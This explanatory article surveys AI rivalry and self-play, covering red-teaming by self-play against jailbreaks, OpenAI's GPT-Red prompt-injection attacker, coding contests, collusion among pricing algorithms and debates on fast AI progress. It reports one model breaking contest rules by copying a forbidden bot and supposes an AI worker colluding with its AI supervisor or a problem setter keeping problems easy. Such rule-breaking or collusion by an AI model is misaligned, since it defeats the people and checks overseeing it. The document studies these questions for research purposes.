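| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything would earn no reward on harmless requests, so training rewards it for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the request's original intent. Without that reward, it could win by turning harmful requests into harmless ones that the defender wrongly refuses.

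Liu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this game is safe at its Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its result by changing its policy. The defender gets a reward of 0 for refusing and less than 0 for a harmful answer. At equilibrium, its average reward must be at least 0, because it could get 0 by always refusing. If any request produced a reward below 0, the attacker would switch to that request, bringing the average below 0. So no request can produce a reward below 0 at equilibrium.

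The proof assumes that training reaches the equilibrium and that the judge is right about what is harmful. KataGo shows how much the first assumption matters. Idealised self-play in Go also leads to a policy that nobody can exploit, but KataGo's training stopped far short of one.

### How much safer the defender became

Liu and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in several ways. The table shows the share of disguised harmful requests that produced harmful answers in two benchmarks, WildJailbreak and DAN. The last column shows the model's win rate in AlpacaEval 2, a test of ordinary conversation in which a judge compares its answers with GPT-4o's.

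| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed collection of attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks plus ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play plus ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Self-play reduced harmful answers more than training on fixed attacks did, but both methods made the model much worse at conversation. Mixing in examples of ordinary conversation restored this ability but made the model somewhat less safe. With these examples, self-play was still clearly better on WildJailbreak but had no advantage on DAN.

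These results also depend on the model. Without hidden reasoning or extra examples, Qwen gave harmful answers to 30.8% of WildJailbreak requests and kept its conversation score at 37.7%. Removing hidden reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse far too many harmless requests, so that it complied with only 53% of them. With hidden reasoning and the extra conversations, Llama complied with 94%, but its conversation score still fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

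According to the paper's abstract, self-play improves safety by up to 95%. This figure comes from plainly harmful requests, where Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, the rate fell by between 38% and 68% for the four ordinary instruction-trained models.

Liu and colleagues used different judges for some of the tests to check that the model hadn't just learned to exploit its judge, and the safety gains remained. The defender also improved against three automated attackers it had not trained with, so it had learned something more general than a list of known attacks. But its protection was far from complete. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, still succeeded against the three Qwen models in 62–80% of cases, compared with 76–88% before training.

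The attacker also benefited from a changing opponent. When it trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. As with GANs, training gives an attacker little push toward new methods while one keeps working.

### Giving the attacker more than one target

Several later systems change how the two sides learn. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) still uses one model for both roles and has a judge score each answer from 1 to 5, so that whatever one role gains, the other loses. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models and freezes one while the other learns. Training for one aim therefore doesn't alter the weights used for the other, but each model learns against an opponent that is temporarily fixed.

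OpenAI has tried the approach on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker focuses on prompt injection, placing instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.

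In smaller experiments, defenders that faced a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those that faced a frozen one. But when the attacker had only one defender to practise on, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues gave it many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked against one model often failed against the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

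Some of GPT-Red's skill carried over to new situations. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, it found more successful attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had. It also achieved all three of its assigned goals against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

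OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one difficult class of attacks, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On datasets and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of this training, it resisted between about 50% and 89% of attacks. These are OpenAI's own figures. The two models also differ in other ways, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain all of the improvement. The lower results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that some of the protection was specific to what GPT-5.6 was trained on.

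### Which side gains more from each round?

The defender has the advantage against an attack that is already known. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The final attacker had still used only 26% as much computation as the final defender, because the defender's total includes KataGo's original training. By this arithmetic, the nine defences added less than 2% to that total. Attacking or patching a superhuman program therefore takes much less computation than building it.

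When two language models train together, the defender can appear to have the advantage. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker succeeded less often as the defender improved. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker alone first to keep the defender from getting too far ahead, as one of the simulated ants did.

In OpenAI's experiments, the attacker kept improving even though its success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) tests each trained side against the original, untrained model and finds that both improved. Its defenders gave fewer harmful answers on nearly every topic in two benchmarks.

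A defender's resistance to the attacker it trained with is still weak evidence of how it will do against the next one. In scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. This was a harder test than replaying recorded attacks, because GPT-Red could refine its attacks by trying them on the model first. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. KataGo also looked safe after it first practiced on ring positions, until Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved version. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to keep training GPT-Red against it, or to train a new attacker from a different starting model.

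## Do rivals keep learning from each other after training ends?

GPT-Red and the programs that attacked KataGo improved because training kept changing their weights. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so contests against a rival don't change the model itself. It can still use those contests through text in its context, notes it has saved or code it has revised. Its developer can also train a successor on records of them.

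After training, a model learns fastest from its context, which is everything it can read while writing its next words, including the conversation so far. Suppose a model is trying to buy something, and the seller has rejected offers of $80, $90 and $95. Those rejections are in the context, so the model can offer $100 a few seconds later without any training. When the session ends, the context is gone, and the next session may start at $80 again.

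A model can use saved notes to apply the lesson in later sessions, but the notes contain only what it wrote down, which may be wrong or out of date. A buyer whose notes give the seller's minimum as $100 will keep overpaying after the seller becomes willing to take $85.

If a model writes a program to compete on its behalf, each improvement also stays in the program, even if the model retains no record of making it. But improving a poker program doesn't make the model any better at writing chess programs.

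Only training a successor changes the weights. Training usually takes weeks or months, and the developer needs access to the records, but every copy of the new model then starts with whatever it learned.

### Programs that improve while the model stays the same

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which short programs called warriors share the memory of one simulated computer and try to crash each other. The memory holds instructions and data together, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's next instruction with one that stops it. In *Digital Red Queen*, researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write the warriors.

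Each run starts with a single warrior. In the first round, the model writes and edits programs to beat it, and the best one joins the list of opponents. The next round's warrior has to do well against both, and the list keeps growing. If $N$ warriors fight for $T$ steps, warrior $i$ scores

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau}$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if the warrior is still running at step $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. At each step, the survivors share the same fixed amount. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the other with 1.5, so a warrior gains both by surviving and by crashing others early.

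The model receives a warrior and an instruction to improve it, but not the results of its earlier attempts. A computer runs the battles and decides what to keep. It stores the best warrior for each combination of two traits: how many processes it starts and how much of the memory it accesses. Storing warriors this way preserves different styles of play, and the search did worse without it. The model itself therefore learns nothing, and all the progress is in the stored programs.

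The researchers first tried this with one fixed opponent at a time, using 294 human-written warriors as targets. For 96.3% of the targets, at least one of the resulting programs could win or draw. But the average program beat or tied only 27.9% of them, so most had specialized in beating the opponent they were developed against.

They then made 96 longer runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. The average share that the winners beat or tied rose over the rounds, though the paper plots this rise without stating its size in the text. One warrior, which the researchers picked as an example of strong performance, beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4.4%.

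Scores rose even when each new warrior faced only the previous winner. Facing the previous ten winners instead of one cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%, which fits the earlier evidence for keeping old opponents.

The separate runs also became more alike. The researchers described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the test opponents, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The code did not become more similar, so different programs came to behave similarly. The method causes some slowing within a run, because each new opponent matters less as the list gets longer, but this doesn't explain why runs with different starting points became more alike.

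The convergence is weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and the researchers' fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. If it also happens between independently developed AI systems, they would gradually surprise each other less, but a single simple game is limited evidence for that.

### Whether models learn from losing

Digital Red Queen tested every change automatically, whereas *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) leaves testing to the models. Before each round, a model has up to 30 turns to edit its program, which then competes in one of six games, including Core War, poker and a tank battle. The model receives detailed logs of the results but has no memory of earlier rounds except what it has written into its files.

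Eight models make 28 pairs, and each pair played ten 15-round tournaments in each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, winning 69.9% of its tournaments.

The models learned little from the logs. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether anything a model had read or tested supported its edits, and checked a sample of its judgements against people's. Every model except the two Claude models made unsupported edits in more than 65% of rounds. In 17% of rounds overall, and 46% of rounds of a game called BattleSnake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost. Models often settled on an explanation after reading only the first lines of a log, before reaching the moment that decided the game.

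They also often didn't check whether a change helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, GPT-5 in 50%, and OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 20%. GPT-5 was both a contestant and the judge, so small differences between the models may not mean much.

The model o3 finished third of the eight, although its edits lacked support in almost 80% of rounds. A model can evidently do well in such a contest by writing good programs from what it already knows, without learning much from its opponent.

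Yang and colleagues also found that the models recovered poorly from losses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but less than a third of those right after a loss. After five losses in a row, it won less than 15%. They take this as a sign that the models can't rethink a failing strategy.

Part of this drop would appear even if no model ever changed its program, because models lose more often to strong opponents. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds against half its opponents and 47% against the other half, which averages 71%. After a loss, the opponent is about 91% likely to be one of the stronger ones, so the model's chance of winning the next round against the same opponent is only 51%. A more uneven mix of opponents could produce the whole drop. A better test would compare each model's later programs with its own earlier ones against the same fixed opponents. *LLM Skirmish*, a five-round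 contest in which models rewrite game scripts after reading the match logs, is also meant to measure learning between rounds.

The models' files were a poor substitute for memory, because notes help only if a later session finds and reads them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used about 18 of them after the round in which it made them.

Seeing the rival's program did not help much either. In extra Core War tournaments, Yang and colleagues gave three models their opponent's code from the previous round.

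| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Win rate | Change from the usual rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

GPT-5 gained the most, although it seldom looked at its rivals' code. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so some of these changes may be due to chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the models could use a rival's code to work out how to beat it.

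### Against programs written by people

Claude Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's program. Yang and colleagues then ranked 58 human-written programs for a game called RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and had models try to climb each ranking. To advance, a model had to win most of seven rounds against an opponent, including the last round. No model reached the top, and most attempts ended because the model lost the last round, often after winning enough of the earlier rounds.

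| Model | Highest RobotRumble rank beaten (of 58) | Highest Core War rank beaten (of 264) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 205 |
| GPT-5 | 51 | 201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 233 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 260 |

It is unclear whether rank 1 is the strongest or the weakest program. The paper calls GPT-5 mini's ranks the best, which would mean it beat nearly every human program. But GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of all eight models in the main tournaments. If rank 1 is the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best, as they did overall, but neither got far beyond the weakest quarter of the human programs. This reading also fits the paper's conclusion that a substantial gap remains between models and human experts.

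All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not describe current ones.

### Borrowing a better program

In October 2026, newer models competed in StarSkirmish, an amateur project that gives each model an hour to write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of AlphaStar's game. The two leading models were GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, Kotzer (2026) reports that Astra was struggling when it downloaded Stardust, a leading bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and used it in the contest.

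Bauer reports in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the rules let models practise against established bots but not read their source code. After Astra copied an existing bot, Kai McPheeters, who created the contest, restored its earlier code and let it continue. According to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra, de OpenAI, no pudo vencer a un bot humano* (2026), the restored program beat higher-level bots within hours. McPheeters had written that Astra "got frustrated", but he also said that nobody can know whether it felt anything like frustration or just calculated that using another program was the most efficient way to win.

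This account rests on press reports, which draw largely on McPheeters' posts and on people who were watching. The reports differ on some details. Kotzer describes Astra as bringing in Stardust as a substitute, while Bauer says Astra built Stardust's code into its own work.

If the reports are right, Astra found a quicker way to benefit from a stronger program than learning to beat it. Its win rate could have risen sharply while its own program stayed the same. The later wins are better evidence of improvement, but if Astra continued in the same session, Stardust's code may still have been in its context even after the old code was restored.

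### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Some systems keep learning while in use, as pricing software can. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products and a learning program sets each firm's price. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

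The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. There are 15 possible prices, and a situation consists of the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, a program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

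Here $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $\delta$ is the weight on the future. Suppose $\alpha = 0.15$, $\delta = 0.95$, the old entry is 100, the profit is 6 and the best entry in the new situation is 110. The new entry is then $0.85 \times 100 + 0.15 \times (6 + 104.5)$, or about 101.6. The programs choose prices at random at first, then rely more and more on their tables.

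Calvano and colleagues measure the result by how far profits rise from the competitive level, $\pi^N$, towards the level that the firms would earn if they acted as a single monopoly, $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, $\Delta$, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that firms gained, averaged between 70% and 90%. If each firm earned 100 under competition and 200 under monopoly, a $\Delta$ of 85% would mean a profit of 185.

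High prices alone don't prove that the programs had learned to cooperate, because they might simply have failed to notice that a lower price would pay. But when one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high ones. To see why this works, suppose that an undercutting firm earns $\pi^D$ once and the competitive profit ever after, while cooperation earns $\pi^C$ in every period. Cooperating is worth more if

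$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

With profits of 230 for undercutting, 185 for cooperating and 100 for competing, the threshold is 45/130, or about 0.35. The programs' weight on the future was normally 0.95, far above this. Their punishments were milder than this calculation assumes because they ended after a while.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions that make punishment work. When they lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from the programs having only 15 prices to choose from. Programs with no memory of past prices also gained little. Cooperation was weaker with three or four firms than with two, but still substantial.

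The main weakness of this evidence is that the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about 590 days at one price change a minute. But prices began to rise much earlier, and Calvano and colleagues had deliberately chosen a slow learning method.

A language model might need far less practice. It can read a rival's recent prices in its context, and its training text contains explanations of price wars, so it doesn't have to fill in a table by trial and error. Liao and colleagues trained copies of GPT-3.5 to negotiate, and those copies also settled into a shared convention, although by mistake.

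### When the pressure to improve weakens

Rivals can both gain by going easy on each other only if some outcomes are better for both, which rules out zero-sum games such as Go. They also need to meet repeatedly, remember what happened and be able to punish a partner that starts competing again. Many commercial uses of AI could meet these conditions, and so could training in which two models earn rewards that don't cancel out. A model that sets problems might learn to keep them easy if the solver could reward it for doing so. An AI system and the AI supervisor that checks its work could reach a similar arrangement.

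Calvano and colleagues show that rivals can stop pushing each other's prices down. They don't show that rivals would also stop improving, because their simulated firms could change only their prices, not their costs or products. A real firm in such a market could still earn more by cutting its costs or making a better product, but it would be in less danger of losing customers if it did neither.

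Developers can make it harder for rivals to accommodate each other by using zero-sum rewards, changing opponents often or hiding the record of past encounters. A language model with fixed weights needs that record to punish a rival and to learn from it, so hiding the record prevents both.

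## How far could rivalry speed up AI progress as a whole?

Playing against itself made AlphaGo Zero better only at Go, and self-play helped language models most when they had little earlier training. To speed up AI as a whole, contests between AI systems would have to produce broader abilities or take over much of researchers' work. AlphaGo Zero set off an argument in 2017 about whether either was likely.

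### The 2017 argument about AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist, had long disagreed about how suddenly general AI might arrive. Yudkowsky thought a single system could improve so quickly that it left everyone else behind, an event both called "foom". Hanson expected many companies to build the necessary parts, so no single project would get far ahead.

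In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program discarded centuries of human Go expertise and played better, and its laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simpler design than before. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge should have been hard to replace, and progress should have needed specialised components from many companies. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky argued that if ordinary improvements could do that, abrupt progress didn't require AI that improves AI.

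Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything it needs by playing. But people had taken centuries to learn Go in the same closed system.

Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not how fast it could improve at one game. Computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting trends to data, but programmers still solved most problems with complicated combinations of them. AlphaGo Zero added one more tool, but he thought it was little evidence of how many more a general AI would need.

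### How the two arguments have held up

One participant in the discussion suggested that Yudkowsky's view would look stronger if AI systems kept gaining abilities for many years without becoming more complex.

Language models partly meet that test. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. Yet GPT-3 could hold a conversation, translate and write working code, though nobody had built a separate tool for each, whereas GPT-2 produced mostly babble. This counts against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need a great many separate parts. However, developers now put their models through several stages of training and add search tools and other software, which looks more like the combinations he described.

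The evidence on the role of human knowledge has favored Hanson's side. Language models became general by learning from human text, while programs that learned only from self-play, such as AlphaGo Zero, have stayed narrow.

No single laboratory has left the others behind so far, if open models really trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Progress has been fast, but much of it has come from using more hardware. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. The four TPUs mentioned at the start of Yudkowsky's post are the ones AlphaGo Zero used to play its matches. Generating training games takes far more hardware, and AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to do it.

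### Competition as a route to general intelligence

Human evolution supports the case for rivalry better than extrapolating from Go does. Our ancestors had to compete and cooperate with other people to survive, and this produced general skills that now let their descendants learn a profession in a few years, even though our ancestors never needed algebra or software to survive.

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, considered whether developers could repeat this with AI. Suppose they put many agents into a rich simulated world and reward each for gathering food. To gather more than their rivals, the agents might work out the physics of the simulation, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. The developers would want these skills rather than the food gathering itself, and the skills might need only a little more training to become useful. Each agent's progress would make the task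 harder for the rest, so the agents would keep facing new problems, as in Leibo and colleagues' automatic curriculum. Ngo calls his proposals for making such agents safe, in the series of posts *Shaping safer goals*, speculative.

He also gave a strong reason for doubt. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, he points out that people once expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but programs mastered all three without developing it. Under what he calls the "hard paths" hypothesis, very few environments lead to general intelligence.

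Human evolution doesn't show that competition reliably produces high intelligence, since only a species that had become intelligent could ask whether it does. Ngo imagines giving other animals as many neurons as people have, with no increase in size or energy use, and letting their brains evolve for a hundred million years. He expects that most still couldn't do advanced mathematics, perhaps because they live alone or gain little from language. Nearly every animal has rivals, so if he is right, competition alone isn't enough to produce that level of intelligence.

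GPT-3, released shortly before Ngo's post, weakens the case for hard paths. It showed that predicting human text already produces quite broad abilities, and Ngo agreed in the comments that this made the choice of environment look less important. The money now going into environments is evidence for the opposite view. A commenter had objected that environments were not scarce, since no one had failed to solve Go for lack of a simulator. Ngo answered that he was mainly talking about the coming decades. Laboratories were reportedly considering budgets of more than $1 billion a year for training environments, which suggests that he was right to expect a shortage.

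### What a closed system needs

Agents that learn only from each other form a closed system, one that takes in no new information from outside. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) that an agent in such a system can master any ability if three conditions hold.

- **Feedback.** The system must tell the agent how well it is doing, often enough to learn from and in line with what people outside the system want.
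- **Coverage.** The agent's experience must stay broad enough to include everything those people care about.
- **Scale.** The agent needs enough memory and computing power.

Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he treats scale as a temporary problem and concentrates on the other two conditions, feedback and coverage. Feedback is hard because the people who judge the result are outside the system. The agent has to learn from a stand-in for their judgement, such as a reward function, and reinforcement learning can correct the agent's behaviour but not a faulty reward. Coverage is hard because the agent produces its own data and may drift towards producing only a narrow range of it.

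Schaul's example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It starts with a collection of theorems and conjectures and earns +1 for each new proof that a checking program accepts. It can also propose smaller statements, prove them and reuse them later. The system may keep improving until it proves the hypothesis. Schaul admits that this example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because a program can check a proof.

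For language in general, he judged that no existing way of training language models gave good enough feedback. Predicting the next word ties a model to real text but can't take it beyond that text. Human ratings reflect what people want, but they have to come from outside the system. A model trained to imitate those ratings can stay inside the system, but the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

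Schaul's proposed solution is to have agents play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. It is easier to design a reliable score for one narrow game than for good use of language as a whole. Another process then has to choose which games are worth playing, which it can judge after the agents have played them for a while. GameSmith's results give this some support, since adding more families of games helped its models much more than adding games of the same kind. But those models were also imitating a stronger one, so the system wasn't closed.

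His general claim is hard to test because it is nearly true by definition. If an agent fails to improve, someone can always say that its feedback wasn't informative enough or its coverage wasn't broad enough. The claim is more useful for diagnosing failures. Go meets all three conditions. R-Zero's majority votes gave increasingly wrong feedback, while Absolute Zero Reasoner got correct answers from a computer and still levelled off, which suggests that its coverage was too narrow.

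Rivalry can help with feedback, since a contest produces a score, and with coverage, since a changing opponent produces new situations. But the Riemann system has no opponent. Where a program can check the answers directly, a developer may get much the same benefit without a rival.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

Suppose contests between AI systems make some research much faster and leave the rest as it was. Let $f$ be the share of the time that goes into work a contest can score, and let that work become $s$ times faster. A project that used to take one year now takes $(1-f)+f/s$ years, so the whole speeds up by

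$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With $f=0.3$ and $s=10$, the project takes $0.7+0.03=0.73$ years, a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

| Share that a contest can score, $f$ | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10.00 |

These numbers are illustrations, because nobody knows the true value of $f$. In these examples, the share of work that contests can score matters more than how much faster that work gets. If contests can score only 30% of the work, doing that part instantly would still leave 70% of the original time. If they can score 90%, making that part ten times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster, but a second tenfold gain multiplies that by only about 1.7.

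Cunningham and colleagues reach the same formula in a different way. In one of their models, two necessary processes each use computing power, and AI improves only one of them. As that process becomes more efficient, it uses a shrinking share of the total computing power, so further improvements to it hardly matter. The researchers call the result a "growth spurt", a burst of progress that stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process.

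The formula can underestimate the overall speed-up. It assumes that people do the remaining work as before, but researchers with more free time could move to the slow parts, and cheap experiments might replace some expensive ones. The formula can also overestimate how much of the speed-up is due to rivalry. If an ordinary test could score the same work just as quickly, the speed-up would come from automatic scoring, and a rival would add only any further gain beyond what the test provides.

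Distillation does more to narrow the gap between companies than to push the leading model forward, because the leader has no better model to copy.

### Which research has a quick, cheap winner

A contest works best when a computer can pick the winner quickly and the winner is also better in real use. For example, two AI systems can each write a version of the same code to make a model run faster, and a computer can check that both versions give the right answer and time them. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work like this, where checking a result takes few resources.

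Contests that take few resources to run may offer only limited gains, though. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already reaches 50% of the hardware's maximum speed, the best possible rewrite can only double the speed.

Designing a new kind of network is much harder to turn into a contest, because a laboratory has to train a model with each design to find out which is better. It could save money by training small models, but the design that works better at a small scale may not be the better one at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest ones. Some improvements evidently help much more at a large scale, and a contest between small models could miss them.

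According to an estimate in the same paper, experiments already took up about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took up the rest. Rival systems could produce new ideas far faster than a laboratory would have the computing to test them.

Deciding what to work on is the hardest work to score, because a good choice may take months to produce results, and by then many other things have changed. After his conversation with Eric Jang, Dwarkesh wrote that language models can already run experiments and tune settings pretty well, but struggle to choose the next question or get out of a dead end.

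Models are also getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report a test by Anthropic that compared AI research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. The share of research that AI can do may therefore keep growing, but contests can't necessarily score all of that work.

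### How strength in games grows with computing power

Even with a perfect contest, better play takes more and more computing. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then compared the best results for each amount of computing.

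Between random and perfect play, ten times as much computing added about 500 Elo points. Doubling the computing therefore adds about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three. By the Elo formula, a player would need about 40 times its opponent's computing to win 99% of the games.

A simple game gives the same two-in-three result. Each player draws random numbers, one for each unit of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computing as its opponent draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Jones suggests that Hex may work similarly, with each player searching a pool of strategies whose size depends on its computing power. He adds that the matching result may be a coincidence.

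Jones also looked for sudden jumps, which might have meant that a network had hit on a key insight, and found none. This is mild evidence against abrupt progress, but progress that is smooth relative to computing power can still look abrupt over time if a developer increases its computing power quickly. Hex also has very simple rules, and Jones warns that other games may behave differently.

Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. If that pattern held, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much computing as a 9×9 one. Real problems can't be measured by board size, but the result shows how a slightly larger problem can use up a large increase in computing.

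Larger networks don't always play better, either. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) examined the same kind of training in four games. In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength grew steadily with the size of the network. In checkers and Oware, a traditional board game, it grew up to a point and then fell. Other training settings produced stronger Oware players, so the networks had not reached perfect play.

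Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to how often different positions come up. In most games, early positions recur far more than late ones, which are nearly all different. Checkers and Oware games tend to converge on a fairly small set of late positions, so these also come up often, although they matter less for who wins. The larger networks got better at judging these late positions and worse at judging the early ones that decide games. Even with unlimited data, a contest can give a learner too much practice at things that matter less for winning.

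### Training agents to cooperate

OpenAI is also training some of its models to work together, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The company trains them alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and rewards them for reaching goals together. The report is based on interviews with Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built programs that play poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Brown said cooperation was very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

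Cooperation turns computing power into better results by dividing the work, and competition does so by making the work harder. Two agents that share a reward for solving a fixed set of problems may solve them all and have nothing left to learn, whereas an opponent that keeps improving can keep the problems difficult. A developer can combine the two, as in hide-and-seek, where the players on each team worked together against the other team.

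In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had taken a few days to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Brown gave most of the credit to the model itself, saying "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He had no evidence that the work needed all 10,000 agents, and OpenAI hadn't tried it with 1,000 because such runs are expensive.

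Other results also suggest that large teams mainly save time. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. A team of 100 did far better than smaller teams when all had two hours, but teams of 10 and 30 caught up when they had longer. But in one study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, teams beat single agents that had plenty of time, and finished one task that a single agent never completed. The study covers only a few tasks, so it is unclear how often this happens.

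Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has estimated how much time a team of AI agents saves. He uses a model from economics in which $N$ agents finish a job about $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, where $\lambda$ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. He puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, 100 agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one but use 4 to 10 times as many agent-hours. Brown doesn't expect teams to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

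GPT-Red is the clearest public case of large-scale rivalry at a leading laboratory, but OpenAI used it to make models harder to attack, so it is weak evidence of whether rivalry makes them more capable in general. Laboratories may well be using large-scale rivalry more in private.

### Could the gains feed on themselves?

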